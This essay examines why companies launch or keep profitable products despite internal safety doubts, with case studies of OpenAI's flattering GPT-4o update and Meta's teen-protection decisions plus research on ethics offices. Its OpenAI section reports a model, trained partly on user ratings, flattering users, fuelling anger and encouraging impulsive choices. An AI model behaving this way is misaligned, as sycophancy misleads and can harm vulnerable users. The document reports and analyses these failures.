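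In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue that tougher competition does not necessarily make suppliers less ethical. Their analysis includes cases where customers buy more when a supplier behaves worse, as when patients want more opioids than are good for them. A viewer who watches late into the night and regrets it the next morning is a similar kind of customer. When competition is tougher, a supplier who behaves well loses more of these customers, but it also earns less profit on each one, so each loss matters less. Under certain assumptions, the two effects cancel out exactly.

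Suppose viewers pay by the hour, and the pause makes an hour of video worth two cents less to them. The company can keep them all by charging two cents less. It will do this if it cares more about preventing the harm from an hour of viewing than about two cents, however many rivals it has. This result requires that prices can move freely, and that both the cost of behaving better and the company's concern about harm rise in proportion to sales.

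A company that does not care about the harm will refuse to pause, however much competition it faces. The result also fails when prices are rigid. A free video app comes close to this case because it cannot lower its price below zero, although it can show fewer advertisements. Dewatripont and Tirole also find that unusually ethical suppliers may be unable to cover their costs when competition is fierce, and then have to behave more like other suppliers. They would rather protect these suppliers than weaken competition in general.

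Other work also suggests the answer depends on the market. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, models practices that raise profits while causing harm, such as misselling. In his model, markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising in a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Experiments have not settled whether competition affects moral behaviour. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, brought together 45 experimental designs that tested this question. The results varied between designs by much more than sampling error would explain, so any single experiment is weak evidence.

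Competition explains fairly well why a company with thin margins abandons a safer design. It is a poorer explanation when the company has large and secure profits, because such a company could usually afford to pause. If it refuses, the reason is more likely to be what its leaders and owners want, or their fear of losing their strong financial position later.

### What the example leaves out

The example's most important omission is uncertainty about harm. It assumes that everybody accepts the figure of $25 million. Suppose the executive believes that the endless feed does only $8 million of harm, but agrees with the team about everything else. Even an executive who cares about strangers as much as about the company would then choose the endless feed, because it would be worth $2 million overall, against $1 million for the pause. To an outsider, this honest disagreement about evidence would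 look the same as indifference. Because the true figure is hard to establish, an indifferent executive could also justify the choice by disputing the estimate of harm. Better research might resolve the honest disagreement, but it would not change the indifferent executive's choice.

The example also puts a dollar value on sleep, which some people would reject on principle, and leaves out the pleasure viewers get from the feed and the possibility that engineers might resign in protest. It treats the harm prevented by the pause as fixed, but if viewers move to a rival's endless feed, the pause prevents less than $20 million of harm, which weakens the team's case as well as the company's.

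Finally, the example offers only two versions of the product. A team might invent a third that earns $9.5 million and does $6 million of harm. Even the executive who ignores harm to others would choose it, since it leaves the company with $9.26 million instead of $9 million. Much of the disagreement about responsible innovation in companies is about how often such a version exists.

### Power and shared value

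Scholars of responsible innovation have made a similar argument that focuses more on power than on prices. *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation* (Blok and Lemmens, 2015) criticises the idea that companies and the people affected by their products can become "mutually responsive" through open discussion, because the participants have different aims and the more powerful ones have more say in defining the problem. In the video company, managers might ask a group of parents how to make the pause less annoying, when the parents would rather discuss whether the feed should be endless.

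Blok and Lemmens also think it naive to expect companies to be fully transparent. Companies profit from knowing things that others do not, and may even benefit from keeping outsiders ignorant, because they can then make claims about a product that they cannot yet justify. They argue that the investor alone is responsible for weighing the risk against the reward. Consultation can give a team better information and perhaps a larger w, but it does not change who decides or who bears the harm.

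Timing can also make it harder for a team to act. Blok and Lemmens draw on the "dilemma of control" described by David Collingridge, an analyst of technology policy. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows how it will affect society. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A video company that discovers the loss of sleep before launch can plan for earnings of $6 million. If it discovers the problem three years later, its budget already includes $10 million, so the pause looks like a $4 million cut.

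Other critics object that responsible innovation avoids politics. von Schomberg and Blok summarise two such arguments in their editorial. Lisann Penttilä holds that economic incentives drive politics out of the discussion, and that responsible innovation needs a political idea of responsibility for the values it promotes to be legitimate. Hannot Rodríguez, Sergio Urueña and Andoni Ibarra argue that economic priorities in EU research policy restrict debates about the future to goals set in advance. This criticism goes further than the economic models, which take the size of the harm as given. If companies also have the most influence over what counts as harm, making them pay a larger share of the official figure will not fully solve the problem.

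The main reply is that companies can often look for "shared value", meaning products that benefit both society and the company. van de Poel, Asveld and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to do responsible innovation in industry*, recommend this after pilot projects with eight companies in the UK, Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Companies responded better when the researchers started from existing practices, such as risk assessments, and broadened them. The researchers also found it useful to discuss conflicts between values openly. One company was developing surveillance drones that threatened the privacy of bystanders, and the project used a tool that blurred the bystanders automatically. All eight companies endorsed the responsible innovation plans that came out of the pilots.

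A team can endorse a plan without being willing to give up revenue for it, and shared value was also hard to find in some of the pilots. A synthetic biology company could not make enough money from products it considered desirable and responsible. Campaign groups had criticised it fiercely and refused to talk to it. The company responded with a new strategy that put profit ahead of public transparency and involving outsiders. In another project, one partner's commercial priorities steered development towards less sustainable products than were possible. The researchers suggested assessing environmental effects earlier, while the results could still influence the design. This would help if the partner had been unaware of the problem, but it would not give the partner a reason to accept lower earnings.

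Shared value is worth looking for, and a team that looks hard will probably find it more often than its managers expect. But it meets the critics' objection only when the team finds it. The eight pilots cannot show how often that happens, particularly as the researchers who ran them also judged the results.

There is better evidence that practitioners will turn down a profitable idea for ethical reasons when the choice is theirs. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked 15 professionals with experience of AI development to assess six ideas for a fictional education company. The invitation did not mention ethics. Working in four teams, the participants rated each idea for customer value, feasibility, cost and potential harm, then agreed on its overall risks and benefits. All four teams judged two ideas high-risk and low-benefit: a system that graded teachers, partly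 from classroom video, and one that watched pupils' faces and movements for signs of cheating.

The teacher-grading system resembles the endless feed because school administrators would pay for it and gain from it, while the harm would fall on teachers. The participants decided that the risks to teachers far outweighed the possible financial benefits. In the terms of the worked example, they gave substantial weight to harm to others. But they also doubted that the system would work well or cover its running costs, so for many of them the ethical and commercial arguments may have led to the same conclusion. No participant's bonus depended on the result, because the company was invented and the teams existed only for the 90-minute workshop.

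Most participants said that in their real jobs they did not help decide which new products to build. The few who did described a hierarchy in which board members or investors often overrode "final" decisions because they preferred ambitious, risky ideas that followed market trends. Senior executives tended to dismiss doubts about whether a product was technically possible. These complaints were mainly about hype and feasibility, but a board that can overrule its experts on those questions can also overrule their ethical judgement about whether to build a product.

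## What happens when a team's judgement conflicts with growth targets?

OpenAI and Meta have faced choices much like the invented video company's. In April 2025 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT that some of its own testers had doubts about, then withdrew it within days. Between 2019 and 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, repeatedly rejected or weakened changes that its staff had proposed to protect teenagers. Outsiders know an unusual amount about both cases because OpenAI published an explanation and its employees talked to reporters, while lawsuits forced Meta to hand over internal documents.

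### How OpenAI launched a flattering chatbot

OpenAI keeps adjusting the model behind ChatGPT after its initial training, partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and OpenAI scores them with "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

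This was a sensible idea, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

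Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the launch tests checked for it. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off.

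OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company saw that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

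### Where the employees' account differs

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the commercial side of the update. For the report, The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the winning version of the update HH. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. Daily or weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

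Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, raised the doubts. One member said the team thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but recorded only a vaguer complaint. But if the people who approved the launch had read the team's discussion, they had a much clearer warning than OpenAI suggests. Neither account names the person who made the final decision.

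The two accounts also describe the A/B test differently. OpenAI attributes its decision to positive signals from users and mentions "usage patterns" only in a general list of what such tests measure. The employees single out whether users return daily, which matters because returning is more closely tied to revenue than liking an answer is.

OpenAI said the version it restored, called GG, had "more balanced responses", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

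The launch of HH is therefore only partial evidence that good team-level reasoning is not enough. The testers noticed a problem, but no account shows that they agreed on a less profitable version and asked for it. An honest executive could have trusted thousands of ratings over the testers' hunch. The flattery also hurt OpenAI's reputation once its most vocal users complained, so the conflict between users and growth came at least partly from a misleading short-term metric. The decision to keep GG is closer to a value conflict, because the company knew about the flattery by then. But an older model would also have been worse at coding and science, which users care about, so the decision was not only about money.

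### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a new model first. These changes to the decision process do not require the testers to reason better than they did in April. But OpenAI did not say that the testers themselves could veto a launch.

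In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. So OpenAI did make a safer product after the episode, helped by the publicity and by research it had already begun.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

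This does not prove that OpenAI weakened a safeguard to reach the goal. A spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Still, if success is measured by daily users, someone who returns because of a delusion counts as much as someone who returns for help with homework.

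### Meta and private accounts for teenagers

Meta's records show a much clearer disagreement. School districts suing Meta and other social media companies quoted hundreds of Meta's internal documents in *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The brief is good evidence of what particular employees wrote, but weaker evidence of how Meta usually behaves, because the districts' lawyers chose the quotations to win a case.

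The commercial background is less controversial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a related case brought by US states, notes that advertisers provided "substantially all" of Meta's revenue in 2024. To maintain that revenue, Meta has to keep up both its number of users and how much they use its apps. The judge also wrote that the parties disputed many facts, including whether the apps are addictive.

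One of the longest disputes inside Meta was about whether teenagers' Instagram accounts should be private by default, which would make it harder for strangers to contact them. In autumn 2019 a Meta researcher organised interviews with Instagram users in Los Angeles, almost all of whom thought younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended this for all teenagers, along with limits on who could tag them or add them to group messages.

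Meta asked its growth team, whose job is to increase use of the apps, what effect the new default would have. In a message, the team predicted that it would "smash engagement". When the idea came up again in March 2020, the growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. In April Meta told the researchers that it would not introduce the default.

According to the plaintiffs, leaders then asked the researchers for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". In private messages, one researcher asked whether safety wasn't the whole point of the team. But in the note they circulated inside the company, the researchers supported the existing settings and argued that the change would stop new users from forming good relationships with people they did not know. Anyone who read only that note would have thought the researchers agreed with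 their managers.

In August 2020 the proposal went back to Meta's leaders. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team opposed it, because it expected the change to reduce the number of teenagers using the app each day by 2.2% in five years. According to internal slides, private accounts would prevent an estimated 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. Meta did not launch the feature, and in later internal messages employees gave the effect on growth as the reason.

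This is close to the evidence needed for the "not sufficient" claim, because several teams asked for a remedy that would leave the company with fewer users, and the company refused. There was some honest disagreement about the benefits. One employee later wrote that a version of the feature had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", Meta's measures of harmful activity. But that doubt does not explain why only the growth team opposed the launch.

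Meta also had no agreed way to compare the two numbers. Someone had to decide how many unwanted messages Meta would need to prevent to justify losing 2.2% of its teenage users, and the researchers who had studied the messages lacked the authority to make that decision.

In 2021 Meta adopted a compromise. New users under 16 saw a screen with the private option already selected, which they could change before finishing registration. A Meta spokesman said that 8 out of 10 young people kept the private setting in tests (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). Teenagers who already had public accounts did not have to switch, and Meta did not extend the default to all teenagers until the end of 2024.

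### A break reminder that almost nobody used

Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder is even closer to the example of the pausing feed. In 2021 a team was developing the reminder to encourage people to stop after a long session. Meta's own research showed that most users never change their settings, so the reminder would work best if it was on by default.

The team could not even test that version on new teenage users. Leaders considered it a "one-way door", a feature the company could not withdraw later without looking bad. According to one document, the team would disregard versions with "material ecosystem regressions", meaning substantial losses in growth, engagement or revenue.

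In effect, the team's goal was to help people stop scrolling, but its guardrail metric was how much they scrolled, so a reminder that worked well would fail the test. The version that passed was one users had to find and switch on themselves, and Meta predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use it.

When safety is the guardrail, it matters how much deterioration the company accepts. The plaintiffs cite a technical document that allowed changes to Meta's ranking algorithm to worsen safety by 0.24% for teenagers, compared with 0.1% for users in general. Meta's expert witness agreed that this could plausibly give teenagers less protection than they should have. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since results for a smaller group are noisier, so a tight limit would produce more false alarms.

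George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified about the reminder at a trial in August 2026. He said that about two in every 1,000 teenage users had taken up Instagram's tools against excessive use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Other internal figures for the reminder range from 0.45% to 1.8%, probably because they count different groups or periods, but all show that the great majority of teenagers never used it.

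Volichenko said that Meta had considered turning the reminder on by default but rejected the idea because it would hurt its core metrics. If those numbers fell sharply, several levels of managers would have had to explain the fall to their superiors. Wanting to avoid that is a more ordinary motive than greed, and even a manager who cares about teenagers' sleep may share it.

### Hidden likes, and what the refusal taught

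In 2019 Instagram announced a test of hiding the number of "likes" on posts. Meta's researchers found that hiding them made people compare themselves with others less often. But it also reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent in the app by 0.29%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw some appeal in the idea but was not convinced that a full launch would be positive.

Meta shelved the project, then offered it in 2021 as an optional setting, which 0.72% of users chose. One employee doubted that Meta would ever launch a broad change for users' well-being if it would not launch this one, which had the company's public support and strong research behind it. Another complained that the standard of proof for such improvements was impossibly high. A team that concludes such changes will not be launched may stop proposing ones that cost money, and the company will then record fewer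 conflicts.

### Meta's reply

Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of using "cherry-picked quotes" and says the company has put teenagers' safety ahead of growth for more than a decade. It cites private accounts and parental time limits as decisions that might hurt Meta's profits. It also says teenagers spent less time on Instagram at night after Meta introduced Teen Accounts, a package of default protections, in 2024. Meta also cites a report by the US National Academies that found no effect of social media on adolescent mental health across the whole population.

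Meta is right that a collection of damaging quotations cannot show how often it accepted its safety teams' advice. The 2024 defaults also show that it can accept lower engagement. However, a minority can be seriously harmed even when there is no average effect across the population, and the lack of an average effect is little evidence about unwanted messages from strangers. Private accounts, one of Meta's main examples of putting safety first, are also the same change it refused to make in 2020.

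The plaintiffs attribute the later change to public pressure and lawsuits, while Meta says it acted because it was right. The timing fits either explanation. One employee thought the 2021 compromise was meant to look good to regulators, so that they would not block a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. That is one person's opinion, but it suggests that at least some staff saw outside pressure as the deciding factor.

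The trials have not settled the disagreement about motives. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told a jury that Meta consistently put profits before safety, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*. Meta's lawyer told the same jury that the company believed it had a responsibility to act. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram, admitted that Meta had not disclosed how few people used its safety tools, but pointed out that it later turned them on by default for teenagers. Meta settled with the states that August, and Platformer reported that break prompts now appear by default after every 15 minutes.

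Some of Meta's failures may also fit Gogoll's explanation, in which knowledge of a harm never reaches the people who could act on it. *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* (Bell, 2026) reports Mosseri's response to evidence that employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety. Better communication would help in such cases, but it would not have changed the August 2020 decision about private accounts, because Meta's leaders already had the recommendations of all six teams.

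### When someone did stop a product

In October 2019, Meta banned popular Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery while it examined the risks. It consulted 18 outside experts, and a large majority recommended a permanent ban because of the filters' effects on body image and mental health. In May 2020, however, Zuckerberg told the product teams to allow the filters again but not to promote them in Instagram's gallery of effects.

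The plaintiffs' brief quotes an internal document that listed competitiveness and growth among the main considerations, since users who wanted the filters might go elsewhere. A senior executive emailed Zuckerberg to object, mentioning a daughter who had been hospitalised partly for body dysmorphia, an obsessive concern with perceived flaws in appearance, but promised to support the decision. So the reviewers' doubts kept the filters off Instagram for seven months while the question was open, but Zuckerberg, as chief executive, could end the ban against their advice.

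An earlier episode at OpenAI had a more lasting result. In 2020 the company's models powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions. Many users fell in love with their companions, and some said they relied on them to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

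Krueger and some colleagues thought letting Replika use the technology was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Eventually OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. This was roughly what the worried employees wanted, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say who ended the relationship or whether the employees' concerns were decisive.

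OpenAI probably gave up much less by saying no than it would have with ChatGPT, because Replika was another company's product and OpenAI was not yet trying to build a mass audience of its own. Turley recalled that when he began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered. In October 2025, when OpenAI was competing for daily users, it announced that it would soon allow adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman said the company had by then been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, so the decision may reflect a better safety record as well as stronger commercial pressure.

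OpenAI's withdrawal of HH was much quicker than any of these decisions, because public ridicule had made the update a liability. The testers had raised their doubts earlier, when the only evidence of users' reactions was favourable.

It also matters whether a company has decided in advance which problems can block a launch. In April 2025 a failed safety evaluation could stop a new OpenAI model, but a tester's unease about its personality could only be weighed against the A/B results. Similarly, five teams at Meta could recommend the private-account proposal, but none could require it.

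### How typical are these cases?

OpenAI and Meta are very large companies that attracted reporters and lawyers, so their conflicts may be unusually severe or just unusually visible. The review by Deng and colleagues covers "responsible AI" (work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety) at a much wider range of employers. More than 120 of its 161 studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development.

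The reviewed studies describe understaffed teams working to timetables set by product developers. Leaders often resist when employees ask for something that would cost money or delay a launch. Startups have more trouble than large technology companies. In several studies, startup staff understood why they should check a model for bias, but the company was struggling to survive and had no dedicated team to do it. This fits Shleifer's argument that firms with little money to spare find ethical conduct hardest to afford. His argument does not explain Meta's choices, since Meta could have survived a 1% fall in advertising revenue.

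Some engineers in these studies respond to resistance by trying to persuade managers that responsible AI will prepare the company for regulation, protect its reputation or please its customers. Others carry on with too few people and burn out, or move to projects with more support. At Meta, according to the plaintiffs, a data scientist and a data engineer quit after Mosseri declined to approve a system they had worked on to detect posts likely to make people feel bad about their appearance. Such departures may remove the people most likely to object next time.

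The review also finds improvements. Before 2023, checks for bias often depended on an enthusiastic individual, whereas more recent studies describe specialist roles, routine tests and oversight boards. In some companies, good documentation of a model's behaviour now counts towards employees' performance targets. These changes should help companies notice problems earlier and give staff time to deal with them. It is less clear what happens when staff recommend a change that would reduce growth.

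The figure of 120 studies counts publications that mention a problem, and several may describe the same company, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of companies override their engineers. The problem is also broader than a conflict over values. A team with too few people to test its product may never discover a harm, so it would have no reason to ask an executive to give anything up.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which 106 of the studies used, with an average of 27 participants. Interviews are a good way to learn what engineers find difficult and what they think they can do about it. But an engineer may not know why an executive rejected a proposal, and may wrongly assume it was about money. People also tend to remember a painful refusal better than a routine approval. Even an accurate account of a refusal doesn't show whether the engineer had judged the harm correctly.

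The Meta documents avoid some of these problems because people wrote them at the time, with estimates of costs and benefits. But they come from one company, and lawyers selected them. To find out how often growth prevails, a researcher would need a complete list of the proposals that several companies considered, including those they accepted. Even that list would leave out ideas that employees never put forward because they expected them to be rejected.

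## Can ethics offices, review boards and employee protest stop a profitable product?

Suppose the short-video company takes its team's worries about teenagers' sleep more seriously. It could hire an ethics specialist, set up a committee to review products before launch, or appoint an advisory council of outside experts. If it does none of this, or ignores the advice it gets, its engineers could sign a petition or refuse to work on the endless feed.

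These mechanisms differ greatly in their formal power over decisions. An ethics specialist can usually measure a problem and recommend a remedy, but the product manager decides whether to adopt it. A review committee may have a formal right to demand changes or withhold approval, although a senior executive can often overrule it. An advisory council can normally only give advice. Protesting employees have no formal power, but they can put pressure on the company by embarrassing it or quitting.

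### The people who "own" ethics

In technology companies, to "own" a project means to be responsible for it across several departments. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call staff who have this responsibility for ethics "ethics owners". They interviewed 17 people from well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. Fifteen were team leaders or senior staff with some responsibility for ethics, and the other two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody.

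Ethics owners' work varies. One gave talks, ran workshops for people with similar jobs at other companies, and reviewed her own company's products. She also turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out problematic customers. Such a guideline can cost a company sales, so her influence went beyond raising awareness.

Interviewees were unsure where in the company an ethics owner belongs. Some companies already had staff for legal affairs, safety, policy and social responsibility, whose work all overlapped with ethics. It was also unclear whether an ethics owner should report to an executive focused on internal matters, such as the chief technical officer, or one who deals more with the outside world, such as the chief executive or chief legal counsel. The choice probably matters, because an ethics owner close to the engineers may see a design earlier, while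 one close to the lawyers may find it easier to object.

 

Ethics owners have to answer criticism of the industry while working within its beliefs. Metcalf and colleagues identify three beliefs that keep leading to ethical crises: that the industry's talented engineers are the best judges of its problems, that tools and checklists can solve ethical questions, and that a company can only do what the market rewards. Ethics owners often adopt these beliefs to get anything done. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. That argument only applies to harms that cost the company money.

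The paper also warns that a review procedure can make a company more tolerant of harm. It draws on Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which found that engineers and managers gradually became used to signs of danger while following their risk procedures. A technology company could likewise approve one small harm after another. This is an argument by analogy, and the interviews do not show that any company had done this.

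### Policies that do not reach the product

Decoupling occurs when an organisation has a formal policy but people make daily decisions without it. The idea comes from research on organisations such as schools, where a head teacher can announce a reform but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) distinguish two forms in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Suppose the video company requires a well-being review before every launch. In the first form, teams skip the review, so the policy is not put into practice. In the second, they complete it carefully but launch the same feed anyway, so the review does not serve its purpose. The second form is harder to detect because the company can produce a completed review for every launch.

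Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may not be typical. Product teams were generally friendly to the ethics workers, but it was hard to get the teams to act on recommendations. Ali and colleagues give three main reasons for this.

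The most basic obstacle was the launch date. Teams often asked for ethics advice after they had trained a model, when a serious change would delay the launch. Metrics were another obstacle. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by allowing harmful activity than by limiting it. The intern never saw evidence that strong, though the company needed no comparable proof to carry on as before. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

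A policy may matter little to the people it is meant to guide. In one interview, a director who did not work on ethics said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and reviewed its own launches. Academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in his division's algorithms.

Without authority, ethics workers have to persuade people one at a time, which puts them at personal risk. Companies judge staff by launches and metrics, so someone who delays a launch may hurt both a colleague's career and their own. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to discover a serious fault just before a launch. He thought he might then have to become a whistleblower, and he saw no protection if he did. Interviewees said that people from marginalised groups often bear more of this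 risk, partly because they are more likely to take up the work.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven of them did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their job descriptions. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models about to go into use. In these cases, individuals took the risk of proving that the work was needed before the company would pay for it.

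The problem also occurs in China. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people there involved in red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its faults before others do. They found that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release, and traced this partly to resistance and inertia within organisations. They warn that red teaming can become a formality, with staff following a process instead of looking for dangers.

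The routine tests and oversight boards that Deng and colleagues found in recent studies are signs of progress. But a compulsory check can be ineffective. Some companies in finance, human resources and healthcare formally required fairness tests without providing anyone who knew how to carry them out.

### Which arguments move a product?

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) distinguishes between whether ethics staff establish their procedures and whether those procedures change products. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight companies. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that mainly sell to other businesses.

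The ethics staff were fairly successful at establishing procedures. They built tools for measuring bias, wrote guidelines, and at some companies made ethics review a standard step before release. They had much less control over whether companies fixed the problems they found, because fixing a problem can delay a launch or remove a feature, while measuring it rarely interferes with anyone's plans. One company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures told a scientist who had joined a major project three months before launch that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

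Of the three arguments that did change products, the strongest was that the law required a change or soon would. Product managers often dismissed ethical risks as speculative, but legal risk meant a specific regulator to satisfy or a lawsuit with a definite cost. One interviewee said that a single lawyer citing a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives.

Ethics staff also presented their concerns as product defects. Companies buying a language model do not want it to invent facts or insult their customers, so the team selling it has a commercial reason to fix both problems. Presenting concerns this way was partly a tactic, but several interviewees believed that an ethical product was one that worked well for everybody.

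Ethics staff could also use a crisis to argue for changes. Companies briefly gave them more control during an election, public unrest or a scandal in the press, and some of the changes outlasted the emergency. During one such period, an engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, and this work later grew into a broader project.

These arguments work even if executives don't care about strangers, because they change what the company expects to gain or lose. In the invented feed example, the threat of a lawsuit raises the share of the harm that the company bears, and so does a scandal, at least for a while. An argument from quality shows that there was no real conflict, because the better product also earns more.

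Ethics staff have none of these arguments against an endless feed that is legal, popular and free of scandal. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat there was "virtually no way" to get the work done when there was no legal risk and the work would badly hurt the product. Concerns about small groups of users also fared badly. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because it was too small a part of the platform to affect the team's main goals.

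Ahlawat and her co-authors call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product a company can release. They found that the successful arguments could also change the ethics staff's own priorities. One interviewee's team had worked on making algorithms easier to understand, then moved to legal compliance. The interviewee felt the work now served the company more than its users.

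Some ethics staff did not want more authority. They saw their role as providing information and thought product managers were better able to weigh it against cost and usefulness. This is reasonable when the product manager's goals include reducing the harm. It is less convincing when the harm is lost sleep, for example, and the manager's bonus depends on viewing time while nobody gets a bonus for protecting users' sleep.

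### What can a review board decide?

When review is compulsory, ethics staff do not have to negotiate a place in the process each time. At the more advanced companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, products judged high-risk passed through several checkpoints, and named individuals had to approve each stage. Teams submitted risk assessments and test results, which senior leaders read closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its most favorable data. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave slower ones for a later version.

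The expectation of a review also affected teams' earlier work, since they knew they would have to answer questions about harm. But product teams kept most of the control over their products. On one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team saw that capability as an exciting feature and refused to reduce it, but eventually accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

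This outcome is typical of the study. The reviewers made the product safer where that required little sacrifice, but gave way on the feature the company most wanted to sell. Ahlawat and colleagues describe review boards requiring changes and reaching compromises, but no case in which a board permanently stopped a product the company expected to be profitable.

Review boards may still have stopped some profitable products. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so a board's greatest successes may be the hardest to find. Someone studying scandals will mostly see the boards that failed. The interviews partly correct this, since insiders would know about cancelled projects, but confidentiality agreements may have prevented them from describing any.

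Rakova and colleagues also asked participants at a machine learning conference what a stronger system would look like. They divided them into 13 groups of four to six and gave each group a description of a typical AI company. Several groups argued that a company should ask whether an AI system is appropriate at all before asking how to make it fair, and must stop the work if the system is inappropriate. They wanted employees, internal committees, investors and board members all to be able to veto a system, and nobody to be able to override the veto for other reasons.

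This proposal would give the video company's ethics committee the power it lacks, but it came from people who already cared about responsible AI, and nobody at the workshop tested it. Giving so many people a veto could block useful products, or lead executives to appoint reviewers who would never use it.

### Is it all "ethics washing"?

Critics offer a harsher explanation for weak ethics offices. They argue that companies never intended these offices to be able to stop a product. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) describes "ethics-washing" as using the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. In 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, argued that companies had strategically funded researchers and conferences to encourage talk of "ethical" technology.

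Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is on the rise but objects to a common reaction to it, which she calls "ethics bashing". Some critics have come to equate ethics with company ethics boards and self-regulation, and therefore dismiss moral philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour or an ivory-tower exercise. Bietti argues that ethics is a way of examining and comparing policies, including company self-regulation. For example, calling an ethics board a sham because it ignores the people harmed is itself an ethical argument.

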